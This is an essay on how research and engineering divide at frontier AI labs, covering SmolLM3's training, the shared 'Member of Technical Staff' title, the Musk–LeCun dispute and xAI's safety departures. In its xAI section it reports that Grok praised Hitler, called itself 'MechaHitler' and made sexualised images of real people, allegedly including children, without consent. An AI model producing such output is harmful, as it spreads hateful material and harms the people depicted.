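# Researchers and engineers at frontier AI labs: what each contributes, and whether the roles should be separate

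## What researchers and engineers do at a frontier AI lab

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their technical staff do two broad kinds of work. Research means trying to answer open questions, such as why a model behaves as it does or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Engineering means making systems run reliably, for instance by keeping a training run from crashing or letting millions of people use a chatbot at once.

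Machine learning has traditionally had separate job titles for researchers and engineers: research scientist and research engineer. The labs now disagree about whether the split makes sense. OpenAI and Anthropic give both groups the same title, Member of Technical Staff, and xAI has abolished the title of researcher. It helps to know what the work involves before judging these policies, so this section follows one model from idea to release.

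### From an idea to a trained model

Frontier labs publish little about how they build their best models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, treats as an obstacle to outside study. Hugging Face, a smaller company that hosts open AI models and datasets, has disclosed far more. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is its long account of the decisions and mishaps behind SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). SmolLM3 is tiny by frontier standards and took 384 specialised chips to train, whereas a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands, but the sequence of steps is much the same.

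The work starts with deciding what the model should be able to do and which design might get it there. Hugging Face wanted a model small enough to run on a user's own device. To choose between designs, the team ran ablations, which are short training runs that use little computing time and change one thing at a time. This is research, and the hard part is picking the experiments. People in the field call skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments "research taste". Even a flawless experiment wastes computing time if it tests a choice that hardly matters. The engineering at this step is the training software, which has to be fast enough for the team to try many ideas.

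Preparing the data mixes research and engineering more closely. Engineers collect text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert what is left into a form the model can learn from. How much of each kind of text to include is a research question, and intuition is a poor guide. Earlier published work had recommended making a quarter of the training data code, on the grounds that code improves reasoning in general. When Hugging Face tried this, scores on English-language tests fell significantly. At 10% code, the English scores were no better than with no code, but the team kept the 10% because it wanted a model that could program.

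Next comes pre-training, the large run in which the network learns from an enormous number of examples. For SmolLM3, this took nearly a month and used 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At first the work was purely engineering. Within hours of launch, the processing speed collapsed. The team traced part of the problem to a shared storage system that kept evicting pieces of the dataset, so it copied the data onto disks inside each machine. The speed kept dropping. The team then reproduced the drops on any single machine it picked, which ruled out faulty hardware. Changing the planned length of the run changed the size of the drops, which led the team to the cause, a data-loading program whose index grew with every training step.

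A worse problem appeared about one trillion tokens in. The training loss, a running measure of the model's prediction errors, was falling as expected, but Hugging Face's tests of intermediate versions showed the new model doing worse than its predecessor, which had little more than half as many parameters. The team had already tested every change to the design and the data. One of the few untested differences was that the new model was too big for one chip, so the software split it across two. The team suspected the split and trained a smaller model with and without it, and the split version did worse. Both chips had been starting from the same random seed, so the two halves of the model began with correlated values. The team fixed the bug with a few lines of code and started the run again.

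It is hard to say whether this was a researcher's job or an engineer's. The fault and its repair were engineering, but finding the fault took a hypothesis, a controlled comparison and earlier test results, which would ordinarily count as research. Hugging Face thinks that if nobody had found the fault, the new model would probably have performed like the old one at almost twice the training cost.

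A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it to do so, first on example answers and then often with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human feedback or, for maths and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Deciding what to reward is research, since a model may learn something other than what its developers intended. Generating and scoring the outputs at scale is engineering, though the two also overlap here. For example, Hugging Face staff discovered by chatting with half-finished versions of a model that their own data-processing code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from the training examples.

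### Testing, release and what comes after

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, the SmolLM3 team adapted an existing test to find out whether the model could reason across several turns of a conversation. A benchmark is a published evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so anyone can use it to compare models. GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Labs often treat building evaluations as a job that combines research and engineering. One OpenAI opening, for instance, is titled *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*.

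Judging whether the resulting score is meaningful is research. It depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the ability or behaviour it is said to measure. For example, a high score on GSM8k, a public set of maths word problems, may mean that a model can reason about arithmetic, or only that its training data included these questions. GSMPlus, a later benchmark, alters the problems while keeping them about as difficult. If a model solves the originals but does much worse on the altered versions, it was probably relying on memory, and its GSM8k score was a poor measure of its reasoning.

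A result can also be sound and still fail to generalise to other tasks, users and conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. The report attributes the gap to outdated tests, models that have trained on the test questions, and tests that cover too narrow a set of tasks.

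Before release, engineers turn the model into a product by adding a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents now do much of the coding at the company, but people still decide whether to launch a model. They weigh the test results against the disadvantages of delay. Even an inconclusive result can affect the release. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, so their engineers added extra safeguards before release.

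After release, engineers keep the service running and ship updates, while the company tries to learn how well the model serves its users. The quickest method is the A/B test, which gives some users a new version and others the old one, then compares their measured reactions. The company might give half its users shorter answers and compare how often each half clicks the thumbs-up button. This can show which version users react to better, but not which does them more good. Crowdsourced votes on model answers have a similar limit. Hugging Face treats them as weak evidence because voters tend to favour flattery and flowery language over usefulness.

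User research, or UX research, is the study of how people use a product, through interviews, observation, surveys or experiments. A user researcher might watch a dozen nurses draft notes with a chatbot and notice that none of them scrolls down to the warning at the bottom. Behavioural research at an AI lab is broader, using the methods of psychology and the social sciences to study how people think, decide and act in response to AI. A behavioural experiment could test whether people are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the chatbot sounds confident.

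Neither fits well under the two traditional titles, as OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert for its Personality and Model Behavior team illustrates. The team thinks about emotional intelligence and how individual users want ChatGPT to behave. Yet OpenAI asks for skills in reinforcement learning and reward modelling and a willingness to debug large codebases, and does not mention psychology or interviewing.

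### Three questions that the debate runs together

Arguments about researchers and engineers often mix three questions: whether their job titles should differ, whether their activities differ, and whether research needs its own time, its own standards of assessment and a say in launches. A lab can answer each question separately. For example, it could give everyone the same title and still set aside months for work that isn't tied to a product, or it could employ hundreds of research scientists and give them no say in launches.

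Companies have traditionally judged research scientists mainly on new findings and research engineers mainly on building what experiments need. For example, a scientist might propose a new way for several AI agents to learn together, and an engineer would build the simulation to test it. Google DeepMind's job advert *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* divides the work in roughly this way, seeking engineers to turn research scientists' hypotheses into solid code and reproducible experiments. The machine-learning writer Chip Huyen gives the same definitions in *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a page on Huyen's site, but adds that on some teams the two do identical work and the titles are mainly a product of bureaucracy. Huyen also writes that scientists have more academic standing and often better pay. One candidate told Huyen he had picked a start-up over a large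 company because the start-up would call him a scientist.

Other adverts barely separate the two roles. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* will lead small research projects and may also scale training jobs to thousands of chips. OpenAI advertises a single opening under three titles, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI). Google DeepMind's AGI safety team thinks of its jobs as one role with more of an engineer or a scientist "flavour", and expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers.

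*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) is a position paper that draws on job adverts and other public statements from six companies, including the three just named. It places four job titles on one spectrum. Research scientist is at one end and machine learning engineer at the other, with research engineer and applied scientist (a title Amazon and Microsoft use for people who turn research into products) in between. People in all four roles need some grasp of model design and of training across many machines. Publishing is a core duty for research scientists but rare for machine learning engineers, and the reverse is nearly true of product deployment.

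Piskala also claims that fluid roles shorten the path from a finding to a product. This may well be true, but the paper cannot establish it, because Piskala measured no outcomes at any company. The evidence is public job adverts and items such as one new hire's blog post about interviewing at Meta, and Piskala concedes that such material can be aspirational.

Research and engineering tasks are easier to tell apart than researchers and engineers. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted more than sixty tasks at frontier labs into six categories. These are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Building and running are mostly engineering and analysing is mostly research, while design includes both research ideas and engineering specifications.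 Within engineering, the researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* distinguished between building a prototype and tuning the performance of an established system, and only the prototype is likely to be part of an experiment.

These activities differ, but one person can do several of them in a day. Whoever tracked down the SmolLM3 bug had to watch the run, analyse the shortfall and rewrite the code. Company statistics make it even harder to separate researchers from engineers. OpenAI uses the same six groups to describe its researchers' work with AI agents, but it counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including some who build infrastructure or manage projects.

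Job descriptions are little help in deciding whether research needs protected time, its own standards and a say in launches, which is a question of priorities. Even people who believe in testing run short of time for it. Hugging Face advises others to settle their evaluations before anything else, but under a tight deadline its own team began training before many of its evaluations existed, and one arrived only days before release. Piskala notes that companies with mixed teams may still assess researchers on papers and patents, and engineers on reliability and code quality. One argument for separate standards is that someone whose performance review depends on shipping by Friday has little reason to run a test that could delay the launch. The argument against them is that people whose reviews depend on papers may prefer publishable questions to the ones that need answering before a launch.

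Job openings give a rough public indication of how much of a frontier lab's work is research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted the labs' open roles for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales-related roles made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Many of these were technical jobs helping customers adopt AI, which made up 11% of all openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI. The count fits poorly with Piskala's statement that frontier labs hire research scientists more often than anyone else, but Piskala's statement is based on an "illustrative" chart that leaves out sales.

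These percentages may not reflect who works at the companies. Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff, and that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to ten hires or none. A lab with a large, settled research staff could have very few research jobs to advertise.

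## One title for everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026 Peter Bailis, formerly chief technology officer of the software company Workday, joined Anthropic as a Member of Technical Staff. Philippe Tillet, who created the chip-programming language Triton at OpenAI, lists the same title on LinkedIn. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色, 2026) uses the pair to show that an outsider can't tell from the title whether someone's technical work is research or engineering, or how senior that person is.

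OpenAI chose a single title deliberately, at least for research and engineering. Its founders thought that separating the two groups would make the research worse, and two of its current or former leaders have explained why in some detail.

### From Bell Labs to OpenAI

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used the title "Member of Technical Staff" for physicists, mathematicians and engineers from at least the late 1920s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, held it there. By the 1960s people at IBM, Texas Instruments and Hughes Aircraft had the title too, according to Stanford research reported in the New York Times and relayed in Sky News Arabia's *A "Vague" Job Title Is Spreading in AI Companies*.

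Bell Labs used titles to rank its staff, not to put them all on the same level. Isshiki notes that by the 1960s it had four grades, with Technical Aid at the bottom and Member of Technical Staff at the top. A Member of Technical Staff could work in almost any discipline, but colleagues knew that person's exact rank.

OpenAI took the title "Member of Technical Staff" from Xerox PARC, the Californian research centre that developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its first chief technology officer, explained the choice in a post on X in February 2023. The founders had thought hard about titles because they did not want to divide people into researchers and engineers. Alan Kay, a computer scientist who had worked at PARC, mentioned that PARC used this one, and Brockman liked it.

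Brockman wrote this more than seven years after the event, but an earlier interview makes it plausible. In *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI* (High, 2016), he named Kay among his influences and said he hoped to build a lab like Xerox PARC.

PARC is also famous for inventions that Xerox failed to sell, and Brockman seems to have had a similar worry about OpenAI. Victor reports in *The OpenAI Coder Who Spun Tech On its Head* that in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with about 50 people, Brockman feared it would become another lab whose researchers tinkered with projects nobody put into practice. That fear would be a good reason to have researchers and engineers work closely together.

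### McGrew's argument: researchers should write the code

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, defends the title at more length in a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He starts with Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group at the time, where many of the people who started OpenAI had worked. As McGrew remembers it, people with a doctorate were researchers, while software engineers prepared the data and turned the researchers' ideas into working programs.

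McGrew thought this was a problem because researchers then felt that data and implementation code were beneath them, or at least not theirs to touch. And a researcher who doesn't write the code can't understand how the system affects the research. For example, someone who writes a program to collect posts from web forums might notice, while checking its output, that people often end long posts with a one-line summary, and realise that a model trained on these posts could learn to summarise. A researcher who receives the same posts as a dataset, already cut up and converted into numbers, is much less likely to notice this.

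McGrew's real example is Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. McGrew thinks Radford is exceptional because he looks very closely at the data each time and asks what it makes possible. Radford wrote his own data-scraping code from the beginning. The essayist and investor Paul Graham observed that the resistance of the paint affects what a painter can make, and McGrew applies the same idea to an AI researcher's data and code.

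The shared title was supposed to let researchers write data code as part of their own job and let people without doctorates do research. McGrew says the second effect became useful later, since several of OpenAI's best researchers, including Radford and Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on the image generator DALL-E, have no PhD and learned the trade at the company.

How convincing is this? It is plausible that researchers learn from handling data and code, but McGrew's only evidence is one very good re­searcher.

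Radford might well have studied his data just as closely under any other title. Google Brain is also an awkward example of failure, because its staff helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. McGrew himself thinks the transformer is one of three ideas that general AI will turn out to have needed. Several of the transformer's eight inventors had no doctorate, so perhaps the divide at Google was less strict than McGrew remembers, or people did good work despite it.

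McGrew's argument also doesn't show that a lab needs a single title. He objects to a division based on doctorates, in which researchers kept away from code. A lab could fix this without abolishing the title of research scientist, by opening it to people without PhDs and expecting all scientists to write code.

McGrew makes a stronger case for the importance of implementation. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024 that reasons step by step before it answers, could not use tools such as web search while reasoning, but its successor o3 could. McGrew says the staff training o1 already knew they wanted this ability, which was difficult to implement and took about six months.

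McGrew also makes an exception for the people who shape a model's personality. He thinks a personality takes a lot of human effort to get right, and he describes those who do it well, such as Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic, as product managers or people with a deep understanding of human nature, rather than "research practitioners". Letting programmers and researchers do each other's work does not bring in this third kind of knowledge.

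### AlexNet: fast code and a well-chosen problem

Brockman's favourite example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, before OpenAI was founded. He discussed it in an interview for the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025).

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which finds patterns such as edges by sliding small filters across an image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the filter by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Processing one photo takes hundreds of millions of these multiplications, and training repeats this dozens of times for every photo in a huge collection. Graphics chips (GPUs) can do many multiplications at once, but only if someone writes code that keeps them busy.

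Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, wrote that code. According to Brockman, others in the lab felt sorry for him because he had very fast code for an image dataset that didn't really matter. Ilya Sutskever, a labmate who later co-founded OpenAI, saw that they should try it on ImageNet, a well-known competition with 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 categories.

Krizhevsky's code could train a large network on all those photos in less than a week, using two graphics cards designed for video games. Without it, ImageNet would have been too slow to attempt at that scale. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2% (an error means the right label was not among the system's five best guesses). Sutskever's choice of problem made this result matter. On the original dataset, the same code might have produced a good result that few people outside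 the lab noticed.

Brockman concludes that a lab needs both ideas and engineering, and should value them equally. He thinks this is even more true now that the engineering can mean running 100,000 GPUs together. When OpenAI started, he expected research scientists with PhDs to come up with ideas and test them. By 2022 he was writing that great engineers could contribute as much to progress as great researchers.

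This argument differs somewhat from McGrew's. Radford did the research and wrote the data code himself, whereas AlexNet took one person with fast code and another who knew what to do with it. That could happen in a lab with separate job titles, as long as the two people talked and the rest of the lab didn't look down on the code, so the story is better evidence for respect between the roles than for merging them. The division of labour in it is also a little artificial, because Krizhevsky was training to be a researcher too.

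### Why researchers don't trust interfaces

Engineers and researchers can respect each other and still disagree. Brockman noticed early on that people from engineering and people from research had opposite instincts about interfaces, which are agreements about what a piece of software takes in and gives back. Engineers rely on these agreements because nobody can keep a whole large system in their head. As long as the software still takes in and gives back what was agreed, its author can rewrite the inside at will, and colleagues don't need to know how it works.

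Researchers have good reason to care about engineering, because a bug in a training system may only make the model slightly worse, with no hint of where the fault is, whereas a bug in ordinary software often causes a crash or an error message.

Suppose a lab trains its model on pieces of text that are each 1,000 tokens long, and an engineer rewrites the program that cuts documents into these pieces so that it runs faster. The new program still takes in documents and outputs 1,000-token pieces, as the interface requires, but it throws away whatever is left at the end of each document. A 2,900-token document loses its last 900 tokens, and an 800-token document disappears completely.

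The code doesn't crash, and the automatic checks pass because every piece has the right length. The model's prediction errors fall during training much as they did before, but the finished model is slightly worse at writing conclusions and short messages. A researcher who trusts the interface could spend weeks looking for the cause in the network's design. Hugging Face's random-seed bug was a real case of the same problem.

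Researchers feel responsible for all the code that could affect their results. Brockman says they will ignore the code behind an interface only if the interface is so solid that they never have to think about what is behind it. This supports McGrew's view that researchers need to be able to read and write the code, since otherwise they can't check it.

But checking everything is slow. On one early OpenAI project, the engineers wrote the code and then debated every line at length with the researchers. Brockman thought the project would never get anywhere, so he started working on it directly and offered about five ideas at a time. A researcher would tell him that four were bad, and he would carry on with the fifth, so rejecting an idea no longer meant throwing away days of coding.

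Brockman now advises engineers who join OpenAI to have "technical humility". He says they should read the code, listen, and assume they are missing something until they understand why the system works as it does, after which they are free to change it. The advice is sensible but one-sided. In the same interview, Brockman did not ask researchers to learn when an interface is good enough to leave alone.

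He also doubts that anyone can solve the problem for good. After a lab solves one version, another appears when it builds a more complicated system, and he believes every other lab has had much the same trouble. OpenAI had adopted the shared title at its founding, so the title evidently didn't prevent the dispute, and changing how people proposed and rejected ideas helped more.

### What Anthropic tells applicants

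Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes a similar case to potential recruits. It says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. All its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, which is usually the place for whoever contributed most. About half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining, and about half have PhDs.

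If these figures are right, Anthropic is very different from Google Brain as McGrew describes it. But the figures come from a recruiting page, and Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at them.

The figure for machine-learning experience is the most informative because it shows that people can join without a background in the field, though not that they can join without research training. A physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a neural network would count in both halves, and the page does not give the overlap. If most of the newcomers to machine learning were physicists and mathematicians with PhDs, Anthropic would be open to other disciplines but would still rely a good deal on academic training.

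The claim about papers is harder to interpret. An engineer might be an author because they designed the experiment, or because they kept the computers running for someone else's. Both deserve credit, but only the first is doing research in the relevant sense. First authorship is better evidence, but "often" could mean a third of papers or nearly all of them. A record of who proposed, built and analysed each experiment would be more useful than a list of authors.

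In the same statement, Anthropic also treats engineers as a distinct group, and people still have to pick a category when they apply. It advises those with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews, and promises them as much say in the company's direction as anyone else.

Job adverts still use more specific titles. Isshiki found Anthropic openings for a "Staff Software Engineer, Claude Code" and a "Research Engineer, Interpretability", although official staff profiles use the common title. In a "title note" on some adverts, OpenAI explains that research and engineering hires share an internal title, but that "Senior Staff" indicates the experience and technical leadership the job requires. In an advert for a recruiter, OpenAI also distinguishes between AI researchers, research engineers and technical scientists. Isshiki argues that companies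 advertise specific titles because job seekers and recruiters still search by them, even if colleagues don't need them.

This evidence shows that the common title is a poor guide to how the labs assign work. It doesn't prove that the two groups work separately once hired, because someone can apply as an engineer and spend most of the next year on research.

### What the title hides

Fewer than half of the employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title Member of Technical Staff, so "one title for everyone" is an exaggeration. In December 2025, 39% of Anthropic's employees on LinkedIn listed it as their current job, as did 31% at OpenAI and 26% at xAI, according to a Stanford analysis reported by Sky News Arabia. *AI labs are giving everyone the same title* (Dunham, 2026) reports more recent figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, of 33% for Anthropic and 30% for OpenAI. At Thinking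 Machines Lab, a newer company, the figure is 75%.

These are shares of all staff, including people in sales and other jobs that the title was never meant for. They also depend on what people write about themselves. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of American LinkedIn users edit the title or description of a job after leaving it. These edits are mainly a problem for estimates of how fast the title has spread, since someone may have renamed their 2023 job in 2026. They matter less for a count of current titles, though an engineer at OpenAI may still prefer to write "engineer" instead of the shared title.

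Older technology companies that use the title usually add a grade. Oracle, for example, has principal and senior members of technical staff. The AI labs leave the grade out, and Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economist at Revelio Labs, told Dunham that they give the same title to people coming from internships and people who were directors elsewhere. Wilkie-Rogers understands from conversations with Anthropic staff that the company still has internal levels and pay bands, though outsiders can't see them from the title.

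Sharing one title has advantages for the labs that have little to do with research. A rival who sees "Senior Staff Research Engineer, Pretraining" on a profile knows whom to poach and for what, but learns much less from "Member of Technical Staff". The New York Times report also raised the possibility that the title obscures who is responsible for building powerful systems, at a time when the public is increasingly worried about them. Secrecy probably wasn't Brockman's original motive, because OpenAI was then a small non-profit that published much of its work, but it may well be one reason the labs have kept the title.

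Giving everyone the same title also doesn't determine who gets computing power. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, and again when OpenAI released a popular image generator in 2025, demand was so high that the company moved computing power from research to serving users. Brockman told AI Engineer that OpenAI tries very hard to avoid this, which he called "mortgaging the future", but he thought it was worth it both times.

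## Opposite policies at xAI and Meta

On 29 July 2025 Aditya Gupta, who worked at xAI, posted on X that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to expand its reinforcement learning with feedback from users. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that the company was dropping the distinction that day. "There are only engineers," he wrote, and he called "researcher" a relic of academia. Shortly afterwards Gupta posted a correction saying that xAI was looking for "solid engineers". NDTV reproduced the posts.

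Gupta's correction changed the job's name but not the work. It is unclear how widely xAI's employees adopted the new name, since many were using the shared title, Member of Technical Staff, on LinkedIn that December.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk on LinkedIn. LeCun had founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, on nearly the opposite principle, that a company should give researchers their own organisation and mostly leave them alone. Less than eight months after the exchange, Musk had announced that xAI needed rebuilding and LeCun had left Meta, so neither company is strong evidence for its policy.

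### Musk's case against the word "researcher"

Musk thought the titles "researcher" and "engineer" disguised a "two-tier engineering system". He has a point, since researchers often have more prestige and better pay. If two people spend their days debugging the same training run, it is hard to justify treating one as superior. But dropping the title "researcher" may only hide the tiers, because a company can call everyone an engineer and still pay one group twice as much.

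He also called "researcher" a "low-accountability" term. If an engineer promises to make training 10% cheaper by March, anyone can check in March whether it happened. A researcher who promises to find out why the model gets worse in long conversations may have nothing to show by then, and a manager will struggle to tell whether the question was hard or the researcher was idle. This is a serious problem for a company that spends billions on chips. But calling the researcher an engineer doesn't make the question easier to answer, and it may just push people towards questions they can answer quickly.

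Musk's best argument is his rocket company, SpaceX. He claimed that it does more cutting-edge research on rockets and satellites than all the university labs on Earth, and that it calls the people who do this engineers. The comparison is hard to measure, but after a string of crashes SpaceX learned to land and reuse the boosters of orbital rockets when no other company could. Its staff must have answered many open questions to do so.

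The career of Lars Blackmore, who led SpaceX's work on landing its Falcon 9 booster, gives some support to both sides. Before joining SpaceX, he helped develop a method at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for steering a spacecraft to a chosen spot on Mars with as little fuel as possible. His success with the Falcon 9 didn't depend on his being called a researcher. But SpaceX could do without a research department partly because NASA had several. NASA paid for Blackmore's earlier work even though it had no product like the Falcon 9 to sell, and it invented the material that SpaceX adapted for the heat shield of its Dragon capsule.

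xAI can borrow in the same way, and it did not have to invent the transformer. Borrowing gets harder, though, as frontier labs become more secretive. Rockets also give clearer feedback than language models do, because a booster lands or it explodes, while a bug in a training run can go unnoticed.

### LeCun's case for separate standards

LeCun replied that a company that judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria risks "killing breakthrough innovation", as quoted in The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*. He described research as long-term exploration in search of new principles, and engineering as building practical things with short-term objectives. He wrote that breakthroughs need teams with a long horizon and few constraints from product development and management.

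A numerical example shows the reasoning. Suppose someone at a lab can choose between two kinds of project. A safe project takes six months and is almost certain to save the company $1 million. A risky one takes three years and has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $1 billion. Over three years, the safe projects would save about $6 million, while the risky one is worth $50 million on average. The company should want its staff to take the risk, particularly if it employs a hundred such people and can expect about five of them to succeed.

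Now suppose the company reviews everyone's results every six months. Whoever takes the risky project will have nothing to show at the first five reviews, and probably nothing at the sixth. All 100 employees, if they are sensible, will pick the safe project, so the company won't get any breakthroughs, even though nobody decided against them. One way to avoid this is to judge researchers by different criteria, such as the quality of their questions and the care they take over their experiments.

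These numbers favor LeCun's position because they assume the lab knows that an idea has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $1 billion, and nobody knows that in advance. A researcher with a bad idea and three years of protection will also have nothing to show at the first five reviews. To tell these cases apart, the lab needs managers with good research taste, which is in short supply.

LeCun's definition also leaves out much of the research that a frontier lab needs. For example, whether a new model gives dangerous advice is an open question, but the lab needs the answer before launch. Researchers working on such questions need independence from the launch team more than they need a long time horizon.

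LeCun's argument is about what people do and how they are judged, so a lab could meet his demands without using the word "researcher". Bell Labs, one of his examples, gave researchers and engineers the same title. If Musk had only dropped the word, the two might have had little to disagree about. But Musk's remark about low accountability suggests he wanted to hold everyone to an engineer's standards, and LeCun was right to treat that as the real issue.

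### What the old industrial labs invented, and who profited

LeCun's evidence was the success of Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC. These industrial labs produced breakthroughs, but that doesn't mean they were good investments for the companies that paid for them.

Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. Its owner, AT&T, used transistors in the telephone network but also licensed the invention to companies such as Texas Instruments and Sony, which made money from transistor radios and other products. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents and to stay out of most businesses other than communications. Bell Labs researchers wrote Unix, the ancestor of many of today's operating systems, in 1969, but because of the settlement AT&T could not sell it as an ordinary commercial product until the government broke up the telephone monopoly in the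 1980s. Bringing the researchers closer to the product teams would not have removed this legal obstacle.

IBM profited more from its lab, though sometimes slowly. In 1970 Edgar Codd, an IBM researcher, proposed the relational database, which stores information in linked tables. IBM was already selling a different kind of database and was in no hurry to replace it. The company now called Oracle read the published research and released a commercial version in 1979, two years before IBM's first. IBM's later product, DB2, still became a large business.

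Xerox PARC is known for wasted inventions largely because of the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display that its researchers had built by 1973. Xerox did not sell a commercial successor until 1981, at more than $16,000 per machine, and Apple's much cheaper Macintosh made the idea popular in 1984. But PARC also developed the laser printer, which earned Xerox billions of dollars. Its inventor, Gary Starkweather, had started the work at another Xerox lab, near the company's copier business, but his manager there wanted him to stop, so he moved to PARC to continue. This is probably the best single case for LeCun's view, because the protected lab developed a profitable idea that the established lab had rejected.

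LeCun's own work is a more awkward case. He joined Bell Labs in 1988 and developed convolutional networks there, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). NCR, an AT&T subsidiary, put his handwriting reader into cheque-processing machines, and LeCun estimates that it was reading more than a tenth of all American cheques by the late 1990s. By then AT&T had split up, leaving the researchers and the cheque business in different companies. The big gains from convolutional networks came with AlexNet in 2012, more than twenty years after LeCun joined Bell Labs and well after AT&T had lost interest. They went mostly to companies such as Google and Facebook.

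The three labs therefore support the claim that protected research can produce breakthroughs, but they give a company's shareholders less reason to pay for it. They are also a selective sample, since people remember the labs that invented the transistor and the personal computer but forget those that spent as freely and invented little. AT&T had a legal monopoly, IBM led the computer industry and Xerox held the key patents on copying, so all three companies could pay for research with no obvious use. Meta could do the same with its advertising income. xAI was a two-year-old start-up that was losing money, so it may not have been able to afford to follow LeCun's advice, even if that advice was right for Meta.

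### xAI after July 2025

Some of xAI's problems began before Musk deleted the title. Earlier that July, its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had put speed ahead of safety to catch up with OpenAI. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the same week without publishing any safety tests, as a second Fortune article (2025) noted.

xAI's safety reporting improved just after the change. In August 2025 it published its first model cards, which describe how a developer tested a model and what the results were. Criticism of Grok 4 is a more likely reason than Musk's change to job titles, but the model cards do show that a company without "researchers" can still have people doing safety research.

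Those people did not stay long. Devin Kim, an engineer, says he complained repeatedly that xAI neglected safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Kim sued in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He also accuses Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, of ignoring safety directives, according to Barrientos's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Around the turn of the year, three more people announced they were leaving: Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning, Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour.

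At about the same time, users flooded X with sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, allegedly including children, without their consent. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Another said that there was no safety work on the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was deliberately making Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship, according to Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. Both spoke anonymously. Given the model cards, the claim that there was no safety work is also an exaggeration if it covers the company's whole history, though it may have been fair by the time they left.

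Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and that a safety department without power would exist only to reassure outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX made very safe cars and rockets without a safety team. He had made the same argument about research, that nobody needs the title of researcher if everyone does research.

He is right that a powerless department is of little use. But his example is misleading, because SpaceX has for years had a vice president for build and flight reliability, whose specific job is to ask whether the rocket will fail, and the government can refuse it a licence to launch. If everyone shares responsibility for safety and no one is specifically assigned to it, each engineer can reasonably assume that a colleague has checked.

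xAI was also losing co-founders. Musk had started it with 11 of them in 2023. Two had left before his post about titles, and Igor Babuschkin left the month after it to start an investment firm. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that six had left by 11 February 2026, including Ba, who had led both research and safety. Musk had just merged xAI into SpaceX in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. He described some of the departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution".

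Some of what the former employees told The Verge closely matches what LeCun would predict if xAI really did judge everyone on quick results. One said that xAI worked fast but was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never got clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. The other complained of "almost zero risky bet", because the company would not try anything that nobody had done before.

It is also what one would expect of any company that started years after its rivals. xAI had to reproduce what OpenAI could already do before it could do anything else, regardless of the job titles it used. Another former employee, Vahid Kazemi, complained that all the AI labs were building "the exact same thing". If he is right, caution is common at labs with quite different job structures.

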